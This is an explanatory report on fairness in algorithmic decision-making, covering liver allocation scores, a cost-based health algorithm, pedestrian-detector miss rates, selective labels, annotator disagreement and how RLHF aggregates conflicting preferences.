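- **Most life-years gained** gets the most out of a scarce organ. Older people lose under this principle, as do people with another illness or a disability that shortens life. Some of the sickest patients may die waiting because they would not live long after a transplant. It is also the hardest goal to measure, because it requires predicting how long people would live both with and without a new liver.
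- **Sickest first** keeps deaths on the waiting list low and is easy to explain. Most countries rank patients this way, according to Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. It disadvantages people whose disease progresses slowly, who may spend years too ill to work. The livers may also provide fewer years of life in total.
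- **Priority to the young** appeals to the idea that everyone should have a chance to live a full life. The patient group that objected in 2015 also argued that a long wait does more damage to a young person's career and plans for a family. The losers are older patients, including some who will die sooner than the younger people ahead of them.

In the invented example, the liver goes to B under the first principle, C under the second and A under the third. Before the UK chose its score, a simulation compared allocation by need, by survival after the transplant and by benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most life-years. A simulation can show what each rule would achieve, but people still have to decide how to weigh a death avoided this year against later years of life.

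The UK already gives children priority for livers. On 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant announced that it would also move children up the queue for hearts from adult donors. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), the old rules put children behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older, and children waited five times as long. The Moral Machine survey found that favouring the young is also popular. But people who would put a child before an adult may not want to favour a 30-year-old over a 60-year-old, so these rules don't settle the dispute over livers.

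People who agree on maximising life-years can still disagree about which reasons for a shorter life should count. A return to heavy drinking is the strongest available predictor of death after a liver transplant, according to Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues. In their survey of 172 UK adults, 76.5% wanted allocation to take account of predicted drinking, but only 21.2% wanted it to consider a patient's predicted contribution to society. One objection to using predicted drinking is that it penalises people for something they haven't done yet and, if they die waiting, will never get the chance to avoid. A system designed to maximise survival can take predicted behaviour into account without anyone deciding that it should. The Transplant Benefit Score, for example, uses hepatitis C status, which is associated with injecting drugs and with drinking.

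An organisation doesn't have to apply one principle to everybody. The liver scheme sends a random 10% of the livers that reach its main adult waiting list to people with less common conditions, for whom the score is unsuitable. It ranks these patients mainly by waiting time. Reserving a share protects a group that would lose out under the main target, although someone still has to decide how large the share should be.

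### Correcting the score and changing the target

NHS Blood and Transplant's early revisions corrected the predictions but kept the target. The original models predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without cancer. As a result, the scheme rarely offered cancer patients livers during its first three years. This was an error rather than a conflict of values. The organisation updated the models in October 2022 and, in May 2023, stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, but neither revision removed the five-year limit.

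Pressure to change the target grew during the 2025 review. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked for more weight on the years gained after the first five, a review of how the score uses age, and some allowance for quality of life. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. PSC Support's *NLOS* statement of September 2025 describes the review's draft recommendations:

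- a score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors added to UKELD
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- a tool for calculating patients' scores
- a way to appeal

How much this would help younger patients depends on what "need" means. If it means severity of disease, a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old with the same test results will rank equally. But if it means predicted time until death, the older patient will probably still rank higher, because older age shortens predicted survival. The review accepted that the risk of death doesn't fully capture need, but found a lack of validated tools for measuring quality of life in these patients.

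NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (November 2025) says that statisticians were still examining what effects the recommendations would have. In December, the organisation's medical director for transplantation, Derek Manas, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) that the review was complete and would move into implementation. Ian Rowe, one of the two people he named to lead this work, is a co-author of the Edinburgh study. At the start of 2026, there was a plan to replace the scheme's target, but the five-year score was still in use.

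### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs, and many used commercial software to choose which patients received it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It did not use race.

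Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the cost predictions worked about equally well for both groups. But the Black patients were sicker, with 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include poorer access to care, distrust of doctors and unequal treatment. Predicting cost therefore made people who had received less care look healthier. The researchers estimated that removing the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

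The researchers then tried other targets on the same data. When they trained a model to predict total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group. When they trained it to predict the number of active chronic conditions, the share rose to 26.7%. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. The new target reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same score, by 84%.

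Diagnoses are also an imperfect target, because they miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. Predicting cost can be useful, for example when an insurer is deciding how much money to set aside for next year's bills. Cost was the wrong target here because the programme existed to help patients with the greatest health needs.

### Questions to ask about a proposed target

Narayanan and colleagues observe that people looking for discrimination tend to inspect a system's inputs, although its target often matters more. The following questions can expose a bad target before deployment.

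1. How does the target differ from what people want? It helps to write both down. "Years of life gained" and "days alive in the next five years" are easy to confuse until they stand side by side.
2. Do people with equal needs get equal scores, whichever group they belong to? Checking this takes a separate measure of need. The Edinburgh researchers used the severity of liver disease, and Obermeyer and colleagues used chronic illnesses.
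3. When does the count stop, and which group has the most to gain or lose afterwards?
4. Does the target depend on how other people have treated the group? Medical costs depend partly on doctors' decisions, and promotions on managers' opinions.
5. Who would come last if every prediction were perfect? Better modelling won't help these people, so the organisation needs a justification that it would be willing to give them in person.
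6. Who would change places under another reasonable target? The builder can find out by ranking the same past cases under both.
7. Who can change the target, and what evidence would persuade them? A patient group warned about the liver score's five-year limit in 2015, and it took until 2025 for an official review to recommend a different score.

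## Checking whose cases and judgements are in the data

Once someone has chosen a target, the system learns it from past cases, which can disadvantage a group in two ways. The group's cases may be missing or rare, so the system never learns to handle them. Or the cases may be present, but with labels that record other people's judgement on a disputed matter. More data may help with the first problem, such as more pictures of children for a car that fails to detect them. But training a content filter on more comments labelled by the same people will only reinforce those people's opinion in its results.

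### A check for missing cases

1. List the groups the system will meet in use, including any that the data don't label.
2. Count each group's cases in the training data and in the test data, and compare them with the group's share of the people the system will meet.
3. Measure the error rate for each group and work out how uncertain it is.
4. Compare the groups again among equally difficult cases, to see whether rarity or something else explains a gap.

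Pedestrian detection in self-driving cars shows why all four steps are needed. A detector draws a box around each person it finds in a camera image. Researchers usually count a pedestrian as detected if the detector's box and the correct box share at least half of the total area they cover, and as missed otherwise. The miss rate, the share of pedestrians missed, is the detector's false negative rate.

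The clearest disparity is between children and adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images and found that they missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average. The detector that missed the fewest adults, 5.1%, still missed 26.6% of children. Of the 20,115 pedestrians with an age label, 591 (2.9%) were children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) had earlier found that all of the 24 best methods then available missed children more often than adults, by a factor of 1.4 on average. Brandão notes that 18% of people in France, where the images came from, were under 15, but that children are often in school during working hours.

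The error rates are uncertain because the data include so few children. One night-time dataset contained 68, so a measured miss rate of 60% could be off by about 12 percentage points in either direction. The gap at night averaged 25 points, which is too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear why detectors miss children, because children are both small and rare in the images. Li and colleagues found that undetected pedestrians tend to take up little of the image, but they didn't compare children with adults of the same apparent size. When they removed up to 80% of the adults from the test images, the gap between children and adults remained. An imbalance in the test images therefore doesn't explain the gap, but an imbalance in the training images still might. The manufacturer needs to know the cause to decide whether to collect more pictures of children or improve the detection of small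 figures.

The evidence that pedestrian detection works less well for darker-skinned people is weaker than its reputation suggests. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, compared eight models on 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned pedestrians. They used average precision, a score that is higher when a model finds more people with fewer false alarms. When a model's box had to overlap the correct one by 75%, the average scores were 67.1% for lighter skin and 55.9% for darker skin. When 50% was enough, they were 92.0% and 91.4%. The models apparently detected both groups about equally well but placed the boxes less exactly around darker-skinned people. Li and colleagues, using the 50% threshold, later found almost identical miss rates of 30.2% for lighter skin and 29.7% for darker skin. Wilson and colleagues estimated that confirming a 5-point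 gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned pedestrians.

An average can also hide a gap that appears only in some conditions. In the tests by Li and colleagues, detectors missed about 17% of both women and men by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

### Pose, hidden joints and size

The largest of these studies, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), covers 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. It groups them by pose and by which of their joints were hidden, rather than by age, sex or skin tone. The eight detectors missed an average of 22.5% of pedestrians when the researchers counted every detection with a confidence of at least 25%.

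| Pedestrians compared | Difference in average miss rate |
|---|---|
| Legs straight and together, compared with bent or apart | 6.8 points higher |
| Elbows straight, compared with bent | 4.9 points higher |
| Seen from the side, compared with the front | 3.0 points higher |
| Seen from the side, compared with behind | 6.3 points higher |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden, compared with visible | 21.1 points higher |
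| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden, compared with visible | 12.2 points higher |
| An eye, an ear or the nose hidden, compared with visible | 4.7 points higher |

The elbow result shows that counting cases is not enough. Three quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows, yet the detectors missed them more often than they missed those with bent elbows. The side view matters most for safety, because people crossing in front of a car are usually seen from the side.

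To check whether size explained the gaps, Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on the half of the pedestrians who were taller than 110 pixels. Every gap kept its direction, and the pose gaps changed by less than 1.5 points. The researchers call the effect of size negligible. That is fair for the leg-position gap, which changed by 0.1 points, but less so for the 3-point gap between side and front views, which changed by 1.2. They didn't examine whether the poses that detectors miss are more common in any social group.

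Some groups can't be checked at all with the usual data. *PMMA* (2026), which introduces a dataset of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, points out that the main driving datasets don't distinguish pedestrians who use mobility aids from those who don't. Nobody can use such data to calculate a miss rate for wheelchair users, however many appear in the pictures.

### From the benchmark to the road

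These studies tested detectors on still images, and none tested a car. Brandão points out that autonomous vehicles commonly use lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and that they take many images of the same pedestrian while approaching. The detectors were also research models, and a manufacturer's own may perform better or worse.

Repeated images reduce the danger for everyone but don't necessarily close the gap between groups. Suppose a detector misses 44% of children and 24% of adults in any one image, and that misses are independent from one image to the next. It would then miss 8.5% of children and 1.4% of adults three times in a row. A child's risk of being missed has fallen by four fifths, but it is now six times an adult's instead of nearly twice. Real images aren't independent, because a child half hidden in one is probably half hidden in the next. Manufacturers can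 therefore use benchmarks to decide which groups to test on the road, but not to predict who will be hit.

A car that detects every pedestrian may still treat some differently. Some developers now use general-purpose language models to help cars make decisions, and these models may have learned human drivers' habits. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite research in which US drivers were less willing to stop for Black pedestrians, who waited 32% longer to cross. The researchers gave four language models 3,157 written traffic scenes and changed only the description of the pedestrian. One small model, Qwen-3, typically stopped in about 70% of scenes, but in only 10% when the pedestrian was described as "paralysed". That word may have lowered the model's estimate of how likely the person was to cross,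 so the result isn't clear evidence of prejudice. With GPT-4o, a much larger model, most differences were not statistically significant.

### When past decisions determine which outcomes are known

Sometimes the records include a person but not the outcome, because an earlier decision prevented anyone from finding out. Universities and employers never learn how the people they rejected would have performed. A court learns whether defendants reoffend on bail only if it releases them. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. Amsterdam's welfare screening model had it too, because it learned from past investigations and so had outcomes only for people who had been investigated.

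For example, a benefits office might have two groups of 1,000 claimants, with 5% of each group claiming too much. The office investigates 100 people from group A and 400 from group B, chosen at random within each group, and finds 5 overclaims in A and 20 in B. If the model's builder labels everyone else as honest, the recorded overclaim rates are 0.5% and 2%, and the model will rate group B as four times as risky as group A.

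Leaving out the people the office never investigated gives the correct rate of 5% for both groups, but only because the selection was random. Suppose investigators had needed strong suspicion to open a case in group A but only weak suspicion in group B, and had found 20 overclaims in each. The rates among those investigated would be 20% in A and 5% in B, so the model would learn that A is four times as risky, even though the two groups are equally honest.

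The check is to calculate the share of people in each group whose outcome is known, and to ask who decided which outcomes to find out and why. If suspicion influenced those decisions, a model's accuracy on people with known outcomes is weak evidence of its accuracy on everyone else.

The most reliable remedy is to collect outcomes for some randomly chosen cases. Estimating a 5% rate of wrongdoing to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 random investigations per group, and nearly all the people investigated will have done nothing wrong. A lender can approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse and accept the extra losses. A court can't release dangerous defendants to get better data, but if it assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can compare the defendants of lenient judges with those of strict ones.

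### What majority voting teaches a model

Labels can also be a matter of opinion. Companies that moderate online content train software on posts that paid annotators have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Several annotators usually judge each post, and the majority's answer becomes the label.

If two annotators call a post offensive and one calls it hateful, majority voting records "offensive". During training, the model gives each label a probability, and the usual penalty is −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the recorded label. This penalty is zero only when p is 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty that the post is offensive, as if all three annotators had agreed. If the builder had instead recorded the votes as proportions, the penalty would be −⅔ log(p<sub>offensive</sub>) − ⅓ log(p<sub>hateful</sub>), which is lowest when the model gives "offensive" a probability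 of ⅔ and "hateful" ⅓.

A minority group among annotators loses influence when a majority vote sets the labels, and again when a model picks the most likely label. For example, 20% of annotators might belong to a community that finds a certain kind of post hateful, while everyone else finds it offensive but not hateful. If three annotators judge each post and the majority decides, only about 10% of these posts will be labelled "hateful". A model that learns from these labels will give "hateful" a probability of about 10%, so when it has to pick one label, it will pick "offensive" every time.

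### The HateXplain study

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined this loss in HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. On 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%), the annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. The researchers think this shows that people draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. But on the other 57%, at least one annotator chose "normal", so the annotators also disagreed about whether the post was harmful at all.

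The researchers then trained three versions of BERT, a language model, on the same posts. The first learned from majority labels and the second from the full split of answers. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs to reach a decision.

| | Majority labels | Split of answers | Output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
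| Accuracy when they disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on posts split between hateful and offensive | 71% | 65% | 50% |

All three models were about 69% accurate overall, but each model's accuracy differed by at least 22 points between agreed and disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't solve the problem and that annotation has to change, for example by replacing the three labels with a scale of harm from 1 to 5.

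Their accuracy scores don't fully support this conclusion, because they measure agreement with the majority's answer. A model that had learned the minority's view perfectly would score badly on disputed posts. The fall in confidence is more useful, because a company could send posts to a human moderator whenever the model's confidence is low.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested one dataset and one family of models, and that averaging the annotators' outputs may have cancelled out the minority's views again. HateXplain also has no information about who the annotators were. The "minority" in the study is whoever lost the vote on a given post, and the results can't show whether these people shared a background or values.

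### Is it just carelessness?

Some outvoted annotators simply made a mistake. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates annotation errors, such as misread instructions and wrong clicks, from legitimate differences of judgement, and recommends clearer guidelines and better training to reduce the errors. Wilson and colleagues found errors when they labelled pedestrians' skin tone. The same annotator gave different answers about the same picture on different occasions, mostly because the pictures were tiny. Labelling became much easier once the researchers left out the small ones.

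HateXplain allows a partial test, because its annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. If people disagreed because they hadn't read the post properly, they should have highlighted different words. Muhumuza and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of words both annotators highlighted by the number at least one of them highlighted. On posts split between hateful and offensive, the overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. Inattentive reading is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the disagreement, but an annotator who misunderstood the definition of hate speech would also have highlighted the right words.

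Disagreement can also remain after data has been thoroughly cleaned. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analyses a survey in which people who use canes, walkers, scooters or wheelchairs looked at pictures of pavement obstacles and said whether they could get past. The survey's organisers had removed 5,239 fraudulent sign-ups and 68 suspicious responses. Even so, at least 80% of an aid's users agreed about a picture in only 36 of the 260 combinations of aid and picture. Manual wheelchair users were split over an obstacle on which cane users largely agreed. A majority vote within each group would still overrule many of its members.

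A builder can separate carelessness from real disagreement with a check on the labels.

1. Keep every annotator's answer, along with whatever background information they agree to give.
2. See whether disagreement is concentrated on particular labels or topics.
3. Show some annotators the same items again a few weeks later. If people contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, the problem is mostly error.
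4. Test whether the answers vary with the annotators' group or attitudes, which random mistakes would not do.

The last of these tests has given clear results for offensive language. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. The more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs, the less offensive they found anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.51). Conservatives also found these posts less offensive (−0.37). Black participants found them slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5). Conservative annotators and those with racist beliefs were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A second study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, found weaker links in the same direction for anti-Black posts.

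These results are evidence against carelessness as the cause of disagreement, but they also complicate the case for preserving every view. If some annotators see nothing wrong with a post because they hold racist beliefs, a builder may have good reason to give their answers less weight. A builder who knows that a disagreement is real still has to decide whose judgement the system should follow.

### Three remedies compared

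**More annotators per item** give a clearer picture of how opinion divides, but they make things worse for a minority if the builder still takes a majority vote. In the example of the community that makes up 20% of annotators, going from 3 annotators per post to 11 would cut the proportion of posts on which the community wins the vote from 10% to about 1%. The cost also rises in proportion to the number of annotators. For a dataset the size of HateXplain, each extra annotator per post means another 20,148 judgements.

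**Keeping the distribution of answers** takes little work if the individual answers still exist. Xu and colleagues urge developers to publish individual answers, including the preference comparisons used to train language models. In the HateXplain study, keeping the distribution made the model less confident in its mistakes but no more accurate. With three annotators the distribution is crude, because a label's share can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. A platform also still has to decide whether to keep a post up when 40% of people find it hateful.

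**Weighting by who is affected** lets an operator choose whose judgements count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each of 17,280 annotators would rate a comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. The operator specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The software repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, averages each jury's predicted ratings and takes the median of those averages. Suppose the women's predicted ratings average 1.6 and the men's 0.6, and a comment counts as toxic above 1. The comment scores 1.1 with a jury of six women and six men, so it counts as toxic, but 0.93 with four women and eight men, so it is acceptable.

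The predictions were much more accurate than a standard model's. The average error in predicting an individual's rating fell from 0.90 to 0.61 overall, and from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators, for whom the standard model was least accurate. A version given annotators' groups but not their individual histories had an error of 0.81, so people's views differ a good deal within groups. When online moderators designed their own juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original data implied, and 14% of classifications changed. The choice of jury therefore matters, but this doesn't mean that the new decisions were better.

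Jury learning needs far more data than the other remedies. Its dataset had five ratings for each of 107,620 comments, along with every annotator's race, gender and politics. Small groups remain a problem, since only 54 annotators in the test were Hispanic, male and conservative. The jurors are also simulated, so nobody from the affected group considers the comment. Recruiting more annotators from targeted groups would improve the predictions, but Muhumuza and colleagues warn that reading abuse directed at one's own community is harmful. They say such work must be voluntary and properly paid, with content warnings and mental health support.

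## Combining conflicting preferences when a model learns from human feedback

Unlike a classifier trained on majority-voted labels, which sorts existing posts, a chatbot has to write new text. Its developers therefore usually ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), combines everyone's choices into a single score for each answer. When people want different things, that score can favour what many people slightly prefer over what a few people badly need.

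### From comparisons to a trained model

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, divide RLHF into three steps.

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, which gives them a starting model.
2. The starting model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r, chosen so that the scores predict people's choices as well as possible.
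3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores. A penalty, λ times a measure of how far the model has moved, keeps it close to the starting model.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A chosen over B) = e<sup>r(A)</sup> / (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>)

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If A and B score the same, it predicts that people will choose A half the time. This rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 99.3% if A scores 5 points higher.

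The second step loses information about disagreement. The formula assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same set of scores, and the reward model doesn't learn who made which choice. It therefore treats someone who wants something different as if she shared the common view but chose inconsistently.

### A slight preference against a strong one

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, but this information matters a great deal to low-income students because the grants help them pay for college.

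Suppose answer A leaves out the grants and answer B includes them. Suppose also that 70% of users prefer A by 1 unit of utility (how much an answer is worth to a person), and 30% prefer B by 5 units. B is then better on average, by 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 units.

If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities, a well-off student chooses A 73.1% of the time and a low-income student 0.7% of the time. Across both groups, students choose A in 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 0.7% = 51.4% of comparisons. The reward model that best fits these choices gives A a reward higher by ln(0.5137/0.4863), or about 0.055.

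Optimisation magnifies even this small lead. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives A 75% of the time when λ is 0.05 and 99.6% of the time when λ is 0.01.

The reward model can't distinguish this population from one in which everyone prefers A by 0.055, because both produce the same 51.4%. A greater need for B wouldn't help the low-income students much either. If B were worth 500 units more to them instead of 5, A would still win 51.2% of comparisons, because they already choose B almost every time.

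Other rules would treat the same preferences differently.

| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons (RLHF) | A | It wins 51.4% of comparisons |
| Majority vote | A | 70% of people prefer it |
| Highest average utility | B | It is 0.8 units better on average |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Usually B | A leaves low-income students with the least |

The last row includes the word "usually" because the rule depends on how much each answer is worth to each group, not just on the difference between the answers. Suppose A is worth 6 and B 5 to well-off students, while A is worth 0 and B 5 to low-income students. The rule picks B, which leaves nobody below 5. Now keep the same differences but make each group's less preferred answer worth 0, so that A is worth 1 to well-off students and B is worth 5 to low-income students. Always giving the same answer would leave one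 group with 0, so the rule gives A five times in six, and both groups average 0.83.

A well-known argument for the average-utility rule, cited in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both make consistent choices between gambles, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. The only rule that fits these conditions is to add up everyone's utility. However, *Who Should We Listen to More* (2026) points out that maximising average utility can leave a subgroup's needs unmet even when the budget could have covered everyone's.

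### RLHF as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that RLHF's reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average probability that people prefer it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. 412 Food Rescue's algorithm uses a similar rule, awarding points by rank.

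For example, suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking.

| Answer | Share preferring it to each alternative | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.6 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 0.7 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.2 |

B wins, although 60% of people would rather have A. If the developers had left out C, A would have won 60% to 40%. Adding an answer that everyone considers worse than B therefore changes the winner, so developers influence the result when they decide which answers people compare. This effect can help a minority. Here it produces a compromise, since B is the minority's first choice and the majority's second.

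Like 412 Food Rescue's points, a Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretend to like B least, B's count falls to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A wins with 0.6. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person. In the Pell Grant example, this rule would give answer A 70% of the time.

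Siththaranjan and colleagues show that RLHF does rank answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because people differ far more over the value of the grant information than over most other content. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone when the data omit something that affects people's choices, such as their income.

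Developers can find where raters disagree by training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when a model learned from the helpfulness choices alone, 77% when it learned from the harmlessness choices alone, and only 53% when it learned from both. Developers can examine the answers with a wide range of scores by hand before they train the chatbot.

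### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility can be lost by relying on comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method may deliver only half of the best achievable average utility.

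The three results below assume that utilities run from 0 to 1, that developers have unlimited comparisons, and that each person chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own utilities. A number β, the same for everyone, describes how reliably people choose the answer they prefer.

- No method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>) if each person makes only one comparison. When β is 5, this is about 2.5.
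- Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this minimum. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons.
- RLHF's distortion can be about twice as high when β is large, even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the model must stay close to the starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. It can even be unlimited if the two answers in each comparison aren't chosen independently.

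The Pell Grant example has a β of 5 when its utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If each group gets no utility from the answer it likes less, the average utility is 0.7 units for A and 1.5 for B, so choosing A gives a distortion of 2.1. NLHF would also choose A, because A wins most comparisons. A better way of processing the comparisons therefore wouldn't have helped the low-income students.

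Better data might help. Gölz and colleagues note that developers could work out how strongly a person prefers each answer if they could see that person's choices repeated many times. Developers should therefore collect several comparisons from each person and record who made them.

These are worst cases, and people disagree about how well RLHF does in general. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a follow-up paper subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

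### Who rates, on what scale, and what happens to disagreement

Developers' ordinary decisions about how to collect ratings also affect the result. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender, scoring each answer on five qualities with a five-point scale. Raters of the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases.

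Some of the disagreement was between groups. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

The researchers then trained seven language models on different groups' ratings using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of answers without a reward model. Answers were 3.4 percentage points less toxic when models learned from women's ratings than when they learned from men's. Emotional awareness was 5.0 points higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 4.7 points higher with white raters' than with Black raters'.

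The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes the model, but it does not show that some groups give better feedback. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers, and its scores for emotional awareness may simply be closer to what white or liberal raters mean by the term. The higher-scoring models were also trained on feedback from the groups that had been harder to please, so the higher scores may reflect stricter standards.

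How the ratings were handled made a bigger difference than which raters were chosen. The table shows how much toxicity fell compared with models without this training.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | 24.2 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | 22.5 |
| All ratings, two-point scale (neutral ratings left out) | 19.8 |
| Average rating of each answer | 22.9 |
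| Majority rating of each answer | 15.8 |
| First person's rating of each answer | 14.6 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative, since keeping all the ratings worked about 53% better than majority voting. But averaging worked almost as well, and it hides disagreement too, so the advantage may come instead from preserving how strongly people felt. The result for unanimous answers is hard to interpret because only about 260 of the 1,761 answers could have qualified, leaving much less to learn from. A fall in average toxicity also doesn't show whether any particular group was better served.

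The training method also mattered. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, DPO cut toxicity by 15.9 points, while group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning, cut it by only 2.0 points.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a single reward model must leave some groups short. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference between how well a model trained only for that group would serve it and how well the shared model does. The gap is at least

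c × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from other groups', and c depends on the technical set-up. For equally distinctive groups, the minimum gap is 1.8 times as large for a group that supplies 10% of the feedback as for one that supplies 50%. The proof assumes that scores are a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the group differs more from some other group than anyone else does.

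Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but the name makes it sound worse than it is. When groups want different things, any shared model will serve some of them less well than a model of their own would. The more useful finding is that the shortfall is likely to be largest for small and unusual groups.

The proposed remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, changes two parts of training. It first sorts raters into groups by assigning each person to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices. It then refits the models and repeats the process until the groups are stable. During reinforcement learning, the method finds the group with the lowest reward at each step and adjusts the language model to serve that group better.

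The researchers tested this on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, using GPT-4 to simulate the raters. With equal numbers of raters in each group, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than chance. On the same pair of groups, a chatbot trained with the ten-to-one reward model beat the original model in 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 57.5% and 60.0%. The test used only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little.

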